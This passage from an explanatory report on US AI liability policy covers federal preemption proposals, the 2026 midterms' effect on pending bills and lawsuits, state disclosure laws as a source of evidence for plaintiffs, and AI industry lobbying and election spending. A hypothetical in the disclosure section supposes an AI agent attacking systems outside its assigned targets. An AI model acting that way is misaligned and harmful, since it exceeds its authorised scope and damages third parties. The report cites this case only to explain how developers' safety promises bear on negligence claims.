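On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption," which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under this rule, a jury could demand more care than the federal minimum without conflicting with federal law. The outline does not specify who would decide which state laws are more protective, and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

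She can consider this because of the midterm elections. In January Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so H.R. 9925 would have to be reintroduced. Democrats still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. A broad shield for developers is therefore unlikely in the next two years, but a strong liability statute would also be hard to enact.

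The elections will also affect some existing lawsuits. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas, two of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, and the new attorneys general can press, settle or drop those cases.

The industry still wants a single national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said at a December 1 panel that conflicting state requirements could drive smaller companies out of some states. The argument is reasonable for reporting forms and age checks, where two states can demand incompatible things. It is weaker for tort law, because makers of cars, drugs and ladders already sell nationally under tort laws that differ from state to state.

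### Bills that would make suits easier

Some lawmakers want to make AI companies easier to sue. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. It would also void contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which would threaten the $100 liability caps in most chatbot terms. States could keep stronger rules. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but developers could still argue that the First Amendment, which Congress can't override by statute, protects the chatbot's output.

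Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a discussion draft in March 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI developers, create a right to sue over defective designs, repeal Section 230, and preempt state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. In October a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

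Senate leaders have been negotiating a bill that could strengthen or weaken tort law, depending on unpublished details. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft whose main provisions would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and preempt state AI laws. The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

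If injured people could sue over a breach of the new federal duty, they would gain a claim that doesn't vary by state. But if only the government could enforce the duty and the bill also preempted state tort claims, they would lose more than they gained.

The blocking power adds another danger, which *Riegel* illustrates. The Court stressed the depth of the FDA's review of high-risk devices before approval, which averaged 1,200 hours per application. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that had received a much lighter review. The more thoroughly an agency examines a model before release, the better the developer's argument that a jury shouldn't second-guess the result. A licensing law can therefore weaken tort law without mentioning it, and people who want both should ask Congress to preserve damages claims explicitly. The FRONTIER Act poses less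 of this danger, because its auditors would assess a developer's safety practices but no official would approve each model.

### Disclosure laws as a source of evidence

The state laws that the FRONTIER Act targets don't give injured people a right to sue, but they could still help plaintiffs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

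Suppose the hospital's developer had promised in its framework to test every agent for attacks on systems outside its assigned targets, and an audit later found that it had skipped the test. The hospital could quote the framework and the audit in its complaint, before it had any right to see internal records, which would make the case harder to dismiss. At trial, the promise would be evidence of what the developer considered careful. Breaking it wouldn't automatically prove negligence, because companies may promise more than the law requires. If most developers promised the same test, the hospital could also argue that the test was the industry standard.

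Mandatory audits also weaken the incentive to stay ignorant that worries Ramakrishnan, since a developer can't avoid creating a record by choosing not to look. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would see a redacted version of the yearly compliance audit, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive it. A plaintiff who got past a motion to dismiss would know that the unredacted original existed and could ask the judge for it.

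Developers can respond by making their frameworks vague, since a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is hard to break. California exempts the incident reports it receives from public-records requests, so a victim may not learn of an earlier, similar accident until discovery. Because these laws concern catastrophes, a judge may decide that they set no standard for a $10 million break-in.

### What companies spend

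AI companies and their investors are spending heavily to influence who writes these laws. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Those totals cover all subjects, so they don't show how much went toward liability.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favors a single national AI standard, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Meta committed about $65 million to state races.

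Trade groups also pay for research. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The group counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025 out of 1,134 introduced. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.
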